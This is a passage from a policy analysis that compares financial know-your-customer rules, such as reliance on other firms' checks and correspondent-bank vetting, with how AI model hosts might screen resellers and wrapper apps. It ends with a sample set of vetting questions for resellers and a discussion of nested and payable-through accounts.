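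On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required American providers of infrastructure as a service (rented computing power, storage and networks) to run a written customer identification program. Providers would have had to establish whether each customer and each of its beneficial owners was American. For foreign customers, they would have had to collect at least a name, an address, the means of payment, an email address, a telephone number and the IP addresses from which the customer connected.

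Section 7.303 dealt with foreign resellers, a term that covered foreign persons who opened an account to supply the service to someone else. An American provider could have worked with a reseller only if the reseller maintained its own identification program, and the provider would have had to give the government a copy of that program within ten days of a request. If there was evidence that a reseller had no working program or wasn't making good-faith efforts to prevent malicious cyber activity, the provider would have had to close the account and report the activity. If the reseller didn't fix the problem, the provider would have had 30 days to end the relationship. A provider or reseller could have obtained an exemption by running an approved program to deter abuse, so the department was willing in some cases to accept good monitoring in place of identification.

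Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office the following January. The proposal appears to have stalled. President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had asked for the duties on foreign resellers. He did not revoke the 2021 order behind the general identification requirement, which he had signed on the last full day of his first term. The department could still revive the rule, but no presidential order now calls for the part on resellers.

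The rule might also have missed most of the trade in model access. It defined a covered service as one on which the customer can run software it chooses. Someone who rents a server on AWS can do that, but someone who sends prompts to Claude on Bedrock uses a program that Amazon runs. Screening customers who use models also differs in practice from screening those who train them. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that customers who train models are typically large and identifiable and commit to long jobs, while model use consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them written by other programs. Ansari expects customer checks to transfer to model use in principle but finds that nobody has worked out how they would operate.

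### The licence requirement of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic's retention rule took effect, a US government letter required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export law defines a foreign person as anyone, wherever they are, who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The requirement would therefore apply to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Boston but not to an American living in Toronto.

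Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off worldwide, Americans included. The government withdrew the requirement on 30 June.

A host could have done little better with its own records. A Boston billing address does not show the engineer's citizenship, and one corporate account on Bedrock may serve thousands of employees. Even the identification program proposed in 2024 would have shown only whether the account holder and its owners were foreign. The engineer's employer would probably have known his or her citizenship, because American employers must check that new staff may work in the country. But the hosts had no procedure for accepting an employer's confirmation, and a wrapper open to the public would have had no such records.

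Firms that resold the models or built products on them lost access for 18 days, however carefully they had screened their own users. A reseller that depends on one model therefore has a commercial interest in how others in the chain screen users, and in keeping records that a host or regulator would accept. It also has a reason to offer models from several developers, although this could help a banned user move from one host to another.

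### What the EU AI Act requires along the chain

The EU's AI Act regulates firms by their role. Under Article 53, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it for regulators and explain its capabilities and limits to the firms that build on it. The article doesn't require those firms to give the developer information about their users.

Developers of the most powerful models have further duties under Article 55. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that, as Ansari notes, doesn't count the computing power spent on using the model afterwards. On Bedrock, Anthropic doesn't see the prompts or answers, so it could learn of an incident there only from AWS, the customer, the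 victim or the press. It therefore needs an agreement with AWS to track and report incidents well.

The Act doesn't require developers to identify their users. The voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 lists limiting API access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. A developer that signed the code can choose other measures if those measures control the risk.

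Downstream firms have heavier duties when they use AI for purposes the Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. The supplier of a recruitment tool built on Claude would have to monitor the tool's performance after sale. An employer using the tool would have to follow the supplier's instructions, report serious incidents and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. These duties protect applicants from a faulty system but would do little to detect a customer who uses a general-purpose chatbot to prepare a cyberattack, a use the Act doesn't class as high-risk. Ansari cites the researcher Kontosis's criticism that the Act puts its duties on model developers and leaves accountability for harm at the point of use largely unresolved.

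Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it demanded records of suspicious use from the developer of a model on Bedrock, the developer would not have them.

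## Rules on relying on another firm's customer checks

A developer whose model runs on Amazon Bedrock could in principle ask Amazon for customer records instead of compiling its own. Financial firms may similarly accept the checks that another firm made on a customer they share, a practice called reliance. The rules differ on who is responsible if those checks were inadequate. FATF, the European Union and the United Kingdom hold the relying firm responsible, while the United States excuses a bank that has met certain conditions.

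### The conditions in Recommendation 17

Suppose Marta Reis's tile company wants to invest spare cash through a broker. Her bank has already checked her passport, identified her uncle as the main owner and recorded what the company does. FATF's Recommendation 17 lets countries decide whether the broker may rely on these checks instead of repeating them. The conditions below come from *Recommendation 17* as published by CFATF, FATF's Caribbean regional body.

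The broker can rely on Marta's bank for every customer due diligence measure except monitoring, which the broker must do itself. The bank could not do the monitoring anyway, because it does not see what the company buys and sells through the broker.

The broker must immediately obtain the necessary information, including the names of the owners and the purpose of the account, so that it can compare later activity with it. The supporting documents can stay with the bank, as long as the broker has taken adequate steps to satisfy itself that the bank will send copies on request and without delay. This saves work and leaves fewer copies of Marta's passport that could be stolen. But the broker may not discover that a document is missing until it asks for it, perhaps years later during an investigation.

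The bank must also have its own CDD and record-keeping measures, and somebody must regulate, supervise or monitor its compliance with them. FATF allows reliance only on financial institutions and the non-financial businesses that its standards cover. Marta's accountant could qualify in a country that supervises accountants, but her landlord could not, even if he knows her well.

Governments must consider country risk when they decide where the other firm may be based. FATF's assessments change, so an acceptable arrangement may become unacceptable within months. On 19 June 2026, the day FATF issued new statements, the Jersey FSC told firms on the island to treat certain listed countries as non-compliant with immediate effect (*Countries and territories in AML/CFT/CPF Handbook appendices updated*, 2026). It also told them to review existing customer relationships and take particular care before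 relying on a firm based in one of those countries.

These conditions are looser when both firms belong to the same financial group. National authorities may then accept the group's programme as proof of supervision and access to documents, if an authority supervises that programme for the whole group.

The broker remains ultimately responsible for customer due diligence (CDD) even when it meets every condition. If the bank never properly identified the uncle, the broker has a customer with an unidentified owner and is accountable for that failure.

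### Reliance, outsourcing and agency

The interpretive note to Recommendation 17, which FATF counts as part of its standards, excludes outsourcing and agency from the recommendation. In reliance, the other firm usually has its own existing relationship with the customer and follows its own procedures. In outsourcing or agency, a contractor makes the checks for the firm, following the firm's procedures and under its control. A company that the broker hires to scan passports is a contractor. Marta has no account with it, and Recommendation 17 does not require anyone to supervise it, because the broker is supposed to control its work.

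EU law sets out what that control involves. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Outsourcing* (2024), which reproduces one article of the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, a firm must notify its supervisor before a contractor starts work. It must confirm that the contractor is qualified, sign a written agreement, and regularly check that the contractor and any subcontractors follow the firm's procedures. The firm must make some decisions itself, including whether to accept a customer, how risky the customer is, and which patterns count as suspicious. It is fully liable for whatever the contractor does or fails to do.

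Liability works the same way in Britain, where firms cannot contract out of their regulatory responsibilities, according to the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group's guidance for the financial industry (JMLSG, 2025). Money-transfer companies such as Western Union are also responsible for the shops that act as their agents.

To protect against bad checks, reliance depends on a public supervisor examining the other firm, while outsourcing depends on the firm controlling its contractor. A firm has neither protection if it accepts checks from a company that it does not control and that nobody supervises.

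### The British, European and American rules

The British rule is regulation 39 of *The Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds (Information on the Payer) Regulations* (2017). The EU rule is in Articles 48 to 50 of Regulation 2024/1624, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Most of that regulation will apply from 10 July 2027, according to the *EU AMLR compliance guide* from Shufti Pro, which sells identity checks. The American rule for banks is in *Customer identification program requirements for banks* on eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

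| | United Kingdom | European Union, from July 2027 | United States, banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks covered | Identity, ownership, purpose | Identity, ownership, purpose | Any part of the bank's customer identification program |
| Acceptable firms | Firms under the same regulations, or foreign firms with equivalent duties and supervision | Firms under the same regulation, or foreign firms with equivalent duties and supervision | Financial institutions with anti-money-laundering duties and a federal regulator |
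| Customer information | Immediately | Without delay, within 5 working days at most | No deadline in the reliance clause |
| Copies of documents | Immediately on request | On request, within 5 working days at most | No requirement in the reliance clause |
| Agreement | Arrangements for copies and for keeping records | Written agreement | Contract with annual certification |
| Who answers for a bad check | The relying firm | The relying firm | The other firm, if the bank met the conditions |

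Britain and the EU both follow FATF closely, but they ban reliance on firms in different sets of countries. Since 30 June 2026 British firms may not rely on a firm in a country on FATF's black list. The EU ban also covers countries that the Commission identifies as having compliance weaknesses, and the Commission has to start from FATF's grey list when it identifies them. A British firm might therefore be allowed to rely on a firm in a grey-listed country when a French firm is not. Both regimes make exceptions for a firm's own branches and subsidiaries if strict group-wide controls apply.

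The EU regulation requires AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, to issue guidelines on acceptable conditions for reliance, each firm's role and how supervisors should examine these arrangements. The guidelines are due by 10 July 2027, the day the main rules start to apply, so firms may have to draft their agreements before seeing them.

The American rule is narrower. It concerns the customer identification program, under which a bank collects a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verifies enough to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. The bank can rely on another financial institution for any part of this program if the customer has, or is opening, an account or similar relationship with that institution too. Three further conditions apply:

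- The bank's reliance must be reasonable under the circumstances.
- The other institution must be subject to an anti-money-laundering program rule and have a federal functional regulator, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission for brokers.
- The other institution must sign a contract to certify every year that it has implemented its program and will perform the agreed checks.

The second condition excludes most foreign banks, regardless of how risky their home countries are. It also excludes many domestic businesses. For example, a bank that finds its customers through a technology company's app normally can't use the rule to rely on that company's checks, because technology companies rarely have a federal functional regulator.

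The regulation does not state what happens if the other institution does its job badly. When the US Treasury and the banking regulators issued the final identification rule in 2003, they explained that a bank would not be responsible for the other institution's failure if the bank could show that its reliance was reasonable and that it had the required contract and certifications. This is a safe harbor, a rule that protects a firm from liability if it met stated conditions, even when harm follows. The protection is limited, because the bank must still comply with every other rule on the account, including the duty to watch for suspicious transactions.

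### When the other firm misses a false identity

Suppose a man opens an investment account at brokerage B with a forged driving licence in the name of Daniel Cole. B's employee skips the database check that would have exposed the forgery. Bank A lets B's customers open accounts and relies on B's identification of them. The man opens an account at A and uses it over the next four months to receive money from people he has defrauded.

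Under the British or EU rules, A answers to its supervisor for the skipped check as if its own employee had skipped it, and its agreement with B does not excuse it. A could not successfully argue that the check was adequate, because B missed a required step. A would have a good argument if B had run every required check and an excellent forgery had passed, since firms must verify identity from reliable sources but do not have to guarantee that every customer is genuine. British law also gives a firm a defence to criminal prosecution if it took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence, so A would want records showing that it had tested samples of B's work.

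Under the American rule, A would not be responsible for the missed identity if it could prove that it met the conditions. It would produce the section of its program that provided for reliance, the contract, B's current certificate, and evidence that B had a federal regulator. It would also have to show that its reliance was reasonable, which would be hard if its fraud team had already traced five forged identities to B and A had carried on as before. If A could not show this, it would be responsible for the failed identification, much as it would be in Britain.

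Under either approach, B answers to its own regulator because Cole was its customer too. A may also be able to sue B for breach of contract. A must still explain why it did not notice strangers' money passing through a new account for four months. The safe harbor covers only A's duty to regulators, so Cole's victims could still sue A for negligence. The contract and certificate would be evidence that A took reasonable care, though a court could find that A should have done more.

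### Whether a safe harbor weakens the checks

The argument for holding a firm strictly responsible for customer checks it relies on another firm to do is that it chose that firm and can stop using it. If it is liable for the other firm's mistakes, it has a reason to choose carefully and keep checking. The argument against is that a firm that will be blamed anyway may prefer to repeat every check. Customers then have to show the same passport repeatedly, each firm pays for the same work, and more databases hold copies of the document.

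Invented figures show how the two rules change A's decision. If A's own check costs $15 per customer and getting the information from B costs $3, reliance saves $120,000 over 10,000 customers. In this example, each missed false identity costs A $10,000 in penalties and investigation. Under strict responsibility, reliance saves A money only if B misses fewer than 12 more false identities than A would have. Under a safe harbor, A faces no penalties and saves most of the $120,000 even if B misses 100 more.

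Strict responsibility therefore discourages A mainly from relying on firms whose checks are worse than its own or whose quality it can't judge. Relying on a good firm with a known record would still be worthwhile. But quality is hard to judge, since a customer who passes with a false identity looks like any other until something goes wrong. A might reasonably repeat B's check because it doesn't know how reliable B is.

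Duplicate checks also have some value. If A and B each miss 1 false identity in 100, for unrelated reasons, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both. The benefit is much smaller if they use the same verification software, because a forgery that gets past it once will probably do so again.

Critics usually say safe harbors reward paperwork. *Reliance contracts*, a thread on BankersOnline's forum for bank employees, includes a sample annual certificate under an agreement dated 26 June 2003. In the certificate's first numbered statement, the signing institution certifies that a named federal regulator oversees it. Such a certificate can be accurate even if the institution's customer checks are poor, and the bank that files it has no immediate reason to look further.

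Two parts of the American rule reduce this danger. A's reliance on B must be reasonable, so A cannot ignore what it knows about B. A federal regulator also examines B, so a false certificate may be discovered. The rule is a weak safeguard if examiners only check that the certificate is on file.

There is little public evidence about which argument is right. The BankersOnline sample shows that at least some American institutions turned the rule into standard forms soon after it appeared, but not how many use them or how carefully. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of false-identity rates under strict responsibility and under a safe harbor. A low rate of reliance in Britain would be hard to interpret, because firms might be avoiding the liability or might find it cheap to buy their own electronic checks.

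### Which conditions AI companies could meet today

Reliance applies when two firms have the same customer, which is often not the case in AI distribution. A student who uses a study app has no relationship with the host, just as a furniture maker in Accra has none with the bank in New York. The New York bank therefore vets the Accra bank rather than relying on its customer checks in the sense of Recommendation 17. Vetting is also the better model for wrappers.

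Some AI customers deal with two firms. A company that uses Claude on Azure has an account with Microsoft, while Anthropic runs the model. An OpenRouter user who connects an Anthropic key has accounts with both OpenRouter and Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic wanted to accept Microsoft's or OpenRouter's checks instead of making its own, and tried to meet the conditions of Recommendation 17.

The division of labour would be familiar, because the firm that runs the model already does most of the monitoring. Getting the customer information immediately would be harder, because the intermediary may never have collected it. The Bedrock form, for example, has no field for a customer's owners.

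The requirement to provide copies of customer documents on request would be even harder to meet. CNAS found that aggregators have no obligation to share their records, and a reseller that collected only an email address and a payment card has no passport copy or company register extract to send. A contract could require the reseller to share its records, but the reseller would also have to start collecting the documents.

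AI resellers do not meet the supervision condition, because no public authority examines how well Microsoft, OpenRouter or a small wrapper checks the customers of its AI services. The American rule would also exclude them, because none has a federal functional regulator for this work. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal would have given the government some oversight of foreign resellers' checks, but it probably would not have covered most model access.

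Anthropic's country list shows where it refuses to sell, but it doesn't show where resellers check their customers poorly. Anthropic does business in Singapore, for example, although many unauthorised resellers run their servers there. A country condition for AI resellers would need evidence about local screening that nobody yet collects.

AI contracts tend to assign responsibility in the opposite way from FATF's rule. Recommendation 17 leaves responsibility with the firm that accepted another's checks, whereas AWS holds its customers responsible for what their end users put into Bedrock. No general law requires AI companies to carry out CDD, so a company that accepts a reseller's word today breaks no such rule and needs no safe harbor from regulators. A safe harbor would help it in a negligence suit, or if legislators created a duty to screen.

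### What could replace the missing supervisor

When a firm relies on another firm's customer checks, a bank supervisor examines those checks and can punish bad ones. An AI host could arrange a private version of both. Independent auditors could test a reseller's checks against a published standard, and the host could cut off a reseller that failed. If Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the main developers accepted the same audit, an aggregator that works with all of them would need only one.

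Resellers usually pay for private audits and can look for a lenient auditor. Hosts could reduce this problem by choosing the auditors or sharing the cost. Audits should also measure how well the reseller's checks work. An auditor could submit forged documents and shell companies with hidden owners, and count how many the reseller accepts. The host could run a cheaper test without the reseller's cooperation by trying to buy access under a false identity.

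Copying only the American contract and annual certificate would be a mistake. A bank that signs a certificate knows that an examiner may compare it with the bank's records. A reseller that nobody examines risks much less by signing a false one, and the resellers most likely to do so are the ones the host most needs to identify. Certification should follow an audit, and the certificate should state what the auditor tested and how many false identities got through.

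Hosts could also borrow the rules on outsourcing. A host could write its resellers' screening procedures, inspect their work regularly, and accept responsibility for the results. This needs no public supervisor, but the inspections take staff, so perhaps a host could manage it for the few aggregators and large resellers that bring it most of its indirect customers, but not for thousands of small apps. A specialist verification company could check those apps' riskier users on the host's behalf, so a two-person study app would not have to store passports.

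None of these substitutes would stop every reseller that hides its customers. Such resellers recruit people to pass identity checks, and an auditor would count those checks as successes unless the standard also tested who controls the account and what it is for.

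## Vetting respondent banks, and what the same vetting would ask of AI resellers

A host that cannot accept a reseller's customer checks can still examine the reseller itself. Correspondent banks must do this with every foreign bank whose customers' payments they carry. The New York bank in the earlier example learns little about the furniture maker in Accra, but it must know a good deal about her bank before opening the dollar account.

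### What a correspondent must find out first

FATF's Recommendation 13, which CFATF reproduces, adds several duties to the ordinary checks on a customer. The New York bank must:

- understand the Accra bank's business fully, and judge from public information its reputation and the quality of its supervision, including any past investigation for money laundering;
- assess the Accra bank's controls against money laundering and terrorist financing;
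- get approval from its own senior managers before the relationship begins;
- understand clearly which bank is responsible for what.

A further duty applies to payable-through accounts, which the respondent's customers can use directly. The New York bank must also refuse to deal with shell banks and satisfy itself that the Accra bank does not let them use its account. A shell bank has no physical presence in the country that licensed it and does not belong to a properly supervised group. Under FATF's definition, physical presence means the bank's real management is in the country, so a local agent or a few junior staff are not enough. A supervisor can do little about a bank whose managers and records are all elsewhere.

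FATF's nonbinding 2016 guidance explains what these duties involve. The New York bank verifies the Accra bank's identity and owners from company and licensing registers. It asks what types of customers will use the account and what volume of payments to expect. It confirms that an independent auditor reviews the controls, a role the Accra bank's own internal auditors can fill. For a riskier respondent, it might read the audit report, interview the compliance officers or visit. FATF says simplified checks are never appropriate for cross-border accounts that carry other people's payments.

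FATF also recommends a written agreement. It can state who else may use the account, how the respondent must answer questions about particular payments, and how either bank can end the relationship. But FATF refused to publish a definitive list of high-risk relationships because it expected such a list to encourage box-ticking and the wholesale withdrawal that the guidance was meant to discourage.

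### Questions about a single payment

Suppose the furniture maker, who usually pays about $40,000, sends $400,000 to a company in an unrelated trade. The New York bank's monitoring system flags the payment, and the bank sends the Accra bank a request for information. FATF's suggested questions include how long she has been a customer, whether the Accra bank considers her high-risk, who owns her business, where the money came from and what she is buying.

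The Accra bank should be able to answer from its files. If it doesn't, the New York bank may report the payment as suspicious and reassess the relationship. The New York bank should also check whether its monitoring would catch similar payments, and consider a respondent's past failures to answer requests when deciding how closely to watch the account.

A correspondent bank normally asks the respondent about a payment after it has gone through. Its questions can therefore expose a pattern of misuse or an unreliable respondent, but they don't stop the first bad payment. An AI host that asked a reseller about a suspicious request would likewise be asking after the model had responded. To stop a single dangerous request, the host needs a filter that works before the model responds.

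### Why "know your customer's customer" confused banks

These procedures help explain the confusion over the phrase. A correspondent must understand what kinds of customers its respondent serves, and it sometimes asks about one of them by name. A cautious compliance officer could easily conclude that the correspondent had to check all of the respondent's customers.

FATF denied this in a public statement in June 2015. Banks welcomed the statement but still wanted to know what their supervisors would expect. In July 2016 the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks that meets at the Bank for International Settlements, asked FATF for more clarity. CPMI's *Correspondent banking* (2016) lists uncertainty about customers' customers among the main reasons banks gave for cutting relationships. FATF's guidance, published that October, repeated that banks had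 no such duty. The Basel Committee now adds that correspondents need not duplicate the customer data that the respondent holds.

The uncertainty mattered because a correspondent that checked too little could face a large fine, while one that closed an account unnecessarily lost only the income from it.

### The Wolfsberg questionnaire

Most correspondents begin vetting with a questionnaire. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, publishes the standard one and released a rewritten version in February 2018. According to its *CBDDQ Publication* (2018), the group aimed to minimize additional data requests, so that respondents would not have to answer different questions for each correspondent.

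Many questions in the Wolfsberg Group's *Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire (CBDDQ) V1.4* (2023) call for a yes or no answer. They include whether a bank provides correspondent accounts to foreign banks, whether it allows "downstream relationships" with them, and whether it has procedures to identify such relationships. AML Intelligence reported that the 2023 version added a section on fraud.

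Under the Wolfsberg Group's *Financial Crime Principles for Correspondent Banking* (2022), the questionnaire is only part of the vetting. The correspondent also considers the respondent's location, owners, senior managers, products, customers and regulatory history, and evaluates its controls against financial crime. Someone from the correspondent should normally visit the respondent, either before the relationship starts or within a reasonable time afterwards. Each correspondent sets its own schedule for repeating the vetting according to risk, and must repeat it sooner if something materially changes the risk, such as bad press about financial crime or unusual account activity.

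Critics of questionnaires usually object that they record a bank's policies and not its performance. DenizBank's Austrian arm has posted a completed copy of the Wolfsberg Group's *CBDDQ V1.4* (2023) on its website. The bank answered that it offers correspondent services to foreign banks, does not allow downstream relationships with them, and has procedures to identify any that exist. These answers may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell from them how often the bank runs the procedures or whether the procedures have ever found a hidden bank.

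The standard-setters agree. FATF calls the Wolfsberg form a possible starting point, and the Basel Committee warns banks not to treat due diligence as a "paper-gathering exercise". The Wolfsberg Group says the two banks should use the form as the basis for a discussion.

Its 2022 principles also tell correspondents to compare what a respondent said about its controls with how they work in practice. The correspondent can look at:

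- unexplained changes in the number or value of payments;
- activity that doesn't match what the respondent said to expect;
- payments without the required information about the payer and payee;
- suspicious-activity reports about the respondent or its customers;
- late, inadequate or missing answers to requests for information.

A correspondent can also examine a small sample of payments closely. The Basel Committee gives the example of a payment message that names the payer as "one of my customers". A respondent that lets such a message through is not applying the rule on payer information, even if it said on the form that it does.

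### How many relationships banks have ended

The CPMI has used data from SWIFT, the network that carries most banks' payment messages, to measure the decline in correspondent banking. It counts active correspondents, meaning banks abroad that exchanged at least one payment message with a country's banks during the period. A bank that deals with several countries is counted once for each, so the total reflects the number of relationships more than the number of banks.

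CPMI's *New correspondent banking data* found that the number of correspondent banking relationships fell by 22 per cent worldwide between 2011 and 2019. It fell by 23 per cent in advanced economies and by 41 per cent in small island states and dependent territories. Both the number and the value of payments grew over the same period.

The decline continued through 2022, the last year in the series. In CPMI (2023), the fall since 2011 ranged from 19 per cent in Northern America to 47 per cent in the rest of the Americas. Adding up the 22 sub-regions gives a worldwide fall of about a third, from roughly 187,000 to 125,000.

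According to the CPMI's 2016 report, banks dropped respondents whose countries seemed too risky, whose customers they could not assess, or whose products and customers were harder to manage. They also dropped respondents that brought in too little business to cover the cost of compliance. This evidence came only from interviews with selected banks in the committee's member countries, which did not include some of the countries worst affected.

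Rice and von Peter (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, put more weight on commercial decisions. In a 2017 survey they cite, about 40 per cent of banks gave a change of business strategy as a reason for ending relationships. About a third said due diligence costs or other economic reasons had made relationships no longer worthwhile, and about 22 per cent cited compliance and reputation. These categories overlap, since compliance costs can make a relationship unprofitable.

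In a comparison of countries that they describe as preliminary, Rice and von Peter also found that those FATF had repeatedly designated as high-risk lost some 20 percentage points more of their correspondents. Growth in trade and the economy reduced losses. They describe part of the retreat as an intended result of efforts to improve the integrity of international finance. The respondents that lost correspondents therefore probably include some with poor controls and others that were merely small.

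### Why the smallest respondents are most at risk

Vetting costs are largely fixed, so they take up a larger share of the revenue from small accounts. If it costs $30,000 a year to vet and monitor a respondent properly and the account brings in $20,000, the correspondent loses money however honest the respondent is. Stricter duties raise the cost of vetting without raising the account's revenue.

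FATF describes a "cascade" in which respondents close their own riskiest customers' accounts to look safer to their correspondents, possibly without anyone having examined those customers individually.

Rice and von Peter found that complete loss of access to correspondent banking was rare, and that most countries could still be reached through longer payment chains. But a longer chain puts another bank between the New York bank and the furniture maker, which makes unusual payments harder to investigate. Strict vetting can therefore reduce transparency if it pushes small banks out of direct relationships.

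The same could happen with AI resellers. If Amazon or Anthropic required every small study app to pass an expensive review, some apps would buy through an aggregator instead, and the host would see only the aggregator's account. Others might turn to unauthorised resellers. Large aggregators would probably gain customers, as the banks that stayed in correspondent banking did.

Banks can lower the fixed cost by using shared databases, known as KYC utilities, in which a respondent files its information once for all its correspondents. The CPMI supported these databases, and the Basel Committee accepts them as long as each correspondent keeps final responsibility for its own checks. AI hosts could share a database of reseller questionnaires on the same terms.

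### Ten questions for a reseller

Nobody supervises AI resellers' customer checks, so a host would find few enforcement records like those a correspondent bank can consult, and would have to rely more on its own tests. The Wolfsberg Group's more recent guidance on non-bank payment companies may be a better model, since countries regulate these companies unevenly. According to the AMLP Forum, the guidance covers the company's business model and its customers' activity, and discusses the difficulty of bundled payments. An aggregator's traffic is similar because requests from many unrelated people arrive through one account.

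A model provider could ask a reseller, whether it is an aggregator, a wrapper or a company that resells plain access, the following questions. Several require numbers, because a reseller could simply answer yes to a question like "Do you remove abusive customers?"

| Question | Evidence that would verify the answer |
|---|---|
| Who owns and runs your company, and where do they work? | An extract from the company register, identity documents for the owners, and a video call with the managers or a visit |
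| What do you sell, to how many customers, in which countries, and how many requests should we expect each month? | A trial account with the product, and the host's own count of requests in later months |
| What do you verify before a customer gets access, and how many applicants did you refuse last year? | Files on customers whom the host picks at random, and test purchases under a false identity |
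| Which customers may resell access, and how do you find those who resell without permission? | A list of permitted resellers, searches of online marketplaces, and a review of accounts that look like many people |
| Do you send us a lasting code for each user with every request? | The number of codes that arrive, compared with the stated number of customers, and the codes from test accounts |
| What do you log, and how long do you keep it? | The record of a test request that the host made through the product several weeks earlier |
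| Who answers our questions about misuse, and how quickly? | The reply to a question about a real flagged request, and the time it took |
| How many customers did you remove for misuse last year, and how do you keep them out? | Dated removal records, codes that stop appearing on those dates, and an attempt by a removed test customer to return |
| Who outside the team responsible has tested these controls, and what did they find? | The full report, sent directly by the tester, with a list of faults still to fix |
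| Has another host, a developer or a payment company ever suspended you? | Court records, and signed permission for the provider to ask those firms |

The contract should allow the test purchases and require the reseller to answer questions within a set time. It should also let the host see customer files, with identifying details redacted when the host doesn't need them. If a cloud platform runs the model, the platform has to make the comparisons with traffic, because the developer may not see any of it. The developer could still write the questions and set the minimum acceptable answers.

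Suppose the study app says it has 4,000 students in Portugal who each send about 30 questions a month, or about 120,000 requests in total. Three months later, the host receives 900,000 requests in a month, mostly long programming tasks, with a peak in the middle of the Lisbon night. The app may have launched a coding course in Brazil, or someone with a student account may be selling access to programmers in Shanghai. The host can see that the original answer no longer describes the business without knowing any student's name. It can ask the app what changed and request the records behind the 20 busiest user codes.

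This comparison would do little to find a user who needs only a few dangerous answers. To find that user, the host depends on how well the app identifies its users and what it logs, which only the tests and sampled files can reveal. A test purchase shows only what happened to one tester on one day, so several unannounced purchases a year would give a better estimate.

Not every reseller needs the full questionnaire. A two-person app that uses an older model to quiz students could name its owners, describe its business, send user codes and give a contact for misuse questions. It could do most of this in an afternoon, and the host could automatically compare its answers with its traffic. An aggregator with thousands of customers, or any company that wants to resell a model like Claude Fable, should answer all ten questions and accept the tests. The host could vet these resellers again every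 year, and sooner if the owners change, volume jumps or a question goes unanswered.

The provider also needs to decide in advance what it will do if a reseller gives an unsatisfactory answer. FATF and the Basel Committee suggest that correspondents consider limiting services, monitoring payments as they happen or visiting the respondent before ending a relationship. An AI provider could cap a reseller's volume or withdraw the most capable models while the reseller fixes its checks. If the reseller does not fix them, the provider should close the account, giving honest customers enough notice to move elsewhere unless the misuse is too dangerous to allow a delay.

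## Payable-through and nested accounts, and thin AI wrappers

Two resellers with equally good controls may give their customers very different access to a model. One passes on any request its customers type, while the other uses the model only to fill in tax forms. Similarly, bank regulators expect more of a correspondent bank when the respondent's customers can use the account themselves, or when other banks send payments through it.

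### Three payments from Accra to Ohio

When the furniture maker in Accra pays the seller in Ohio through an ordinary correspondent account, her bank can examine the payment before sending it to the New York bank. The New York bank sees her name in the payment message but takes instructions only from the Accra bank.

Suppose instead that she banks with a small savings bank in Kumasi, which has no dollar account and relies on the Accra bank's. This is a nested account, and the payment takes an extra step:

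1. She instructs the Kumasi bank, which debits her account.
2. The Kumasi bank asks the Accra bank to pay the seller.
3. The Accra bank debits the Kumasi bank's account and sends a payment message to New York.
4. The New York bank debits the Accra bank's dollar account and pays the seller's bank in Ohio.

The New York bank's ledger looks the same as before. If the payment message is complete, it also names the furniture maker and the Kumasi bank, and an attentive analyst may notice the unfamiliar institution. If the Accra bank leaves the Kumasi bank out, the New York bank can't tell this payment from one by the Accra bank's own customer. The Accra bank has no file on the furniture maker either, so it has to pass any question from the New York bank on to the Kumasi bank. Nesting is legal and often useful, since a small bank may be unable to find its own correspondent.

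A payable-through account removes a step. The Accra bank gives the furniture maker a chequebook for its New York account, perhaps with a subaccount in her name:

1. She writes the seller a cheque for $40,000.
2. The seller deposits it in Ohio, and his bank presents it to the New York bank.
3. The New York bank pays it from the Accra bank's account.
4. The Accra bank sees the payment on its statement.

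The New York bank now handles her instructions directly. If she has a subaccount, it can follow her activity over time and block her without affecting anyone else. But no American bank has checked her, even though she can use an American account. Her passport and business records are still in Accra, and the Accra bank had no chance to stop the cheque.

### How a bank without an office reached New York

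Senator Carl Levin's staff on the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent a year studying how criminals used such accounts. Their February 2001 report, *Correspondent Banking: A Gateway for Money Laundering*, described American banks moving money for foreign banks they had never heard of.

Hanover Bank had a licence from Antigua and Barbuda and no physical presence. The staff's list of the American correspondents they examined shows none with an account in Hanover's name. Hanover instead received money through Standard Bank (Jersey), which had an account at Harris Bank International in New York. Harris could receive a wire transfer for Standard Bank, which would credit Hanover, which would credit its customer. Harris's ledger would show money arriving for a bank in Jersey. Even careful vetting of the Jersey bank's owners and finances would not have revealed Hanover. Harris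 would have had to ask which other banks used the account, or notice Hanover's name in a message.

A nested bank could also reach several correspondents through one relationship. American International Bank, an offshore bank in Antigua, had accounts with six correspondents that the staff examined. Caribbean American Bank, which had no office, used American International's correspondents and may have had access to all six.

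The staff began with American criminal and civil cases, so their ten case histories can't show how common hidden nesting was. Their finding that American banks rarely asked respondent banks about it is better supported, because they also surveyed 20 banks and interviewed many bankers. In *Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, Levin (2001) told a hearing that criminals could do through a foreign bank's account what they could not readily do directly.

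The banks usually examined a foreign bank's management and finances before lending it their own money, but not when they only moved its payments for a fee. AI hosts similarly have little commercial reason to investigate a business that prepays, since it can't leave an unpaid bill.

### Who must look behind the respondent

FATF's Recommendation 13 sets a specific duty for payable-through accounts. In the text that CFATF reproduces, the correspondent must be satisfied that the respondent has carried out CDD on the customers who have direct access to the account, and that it can provide the relevant information on request. The New York bank itself still doesn't have to check the furniture maker, but it must be satisfied that the Accra bank has checked the particular customers who can use the account, not just that the Accra bank's controls are good in general.

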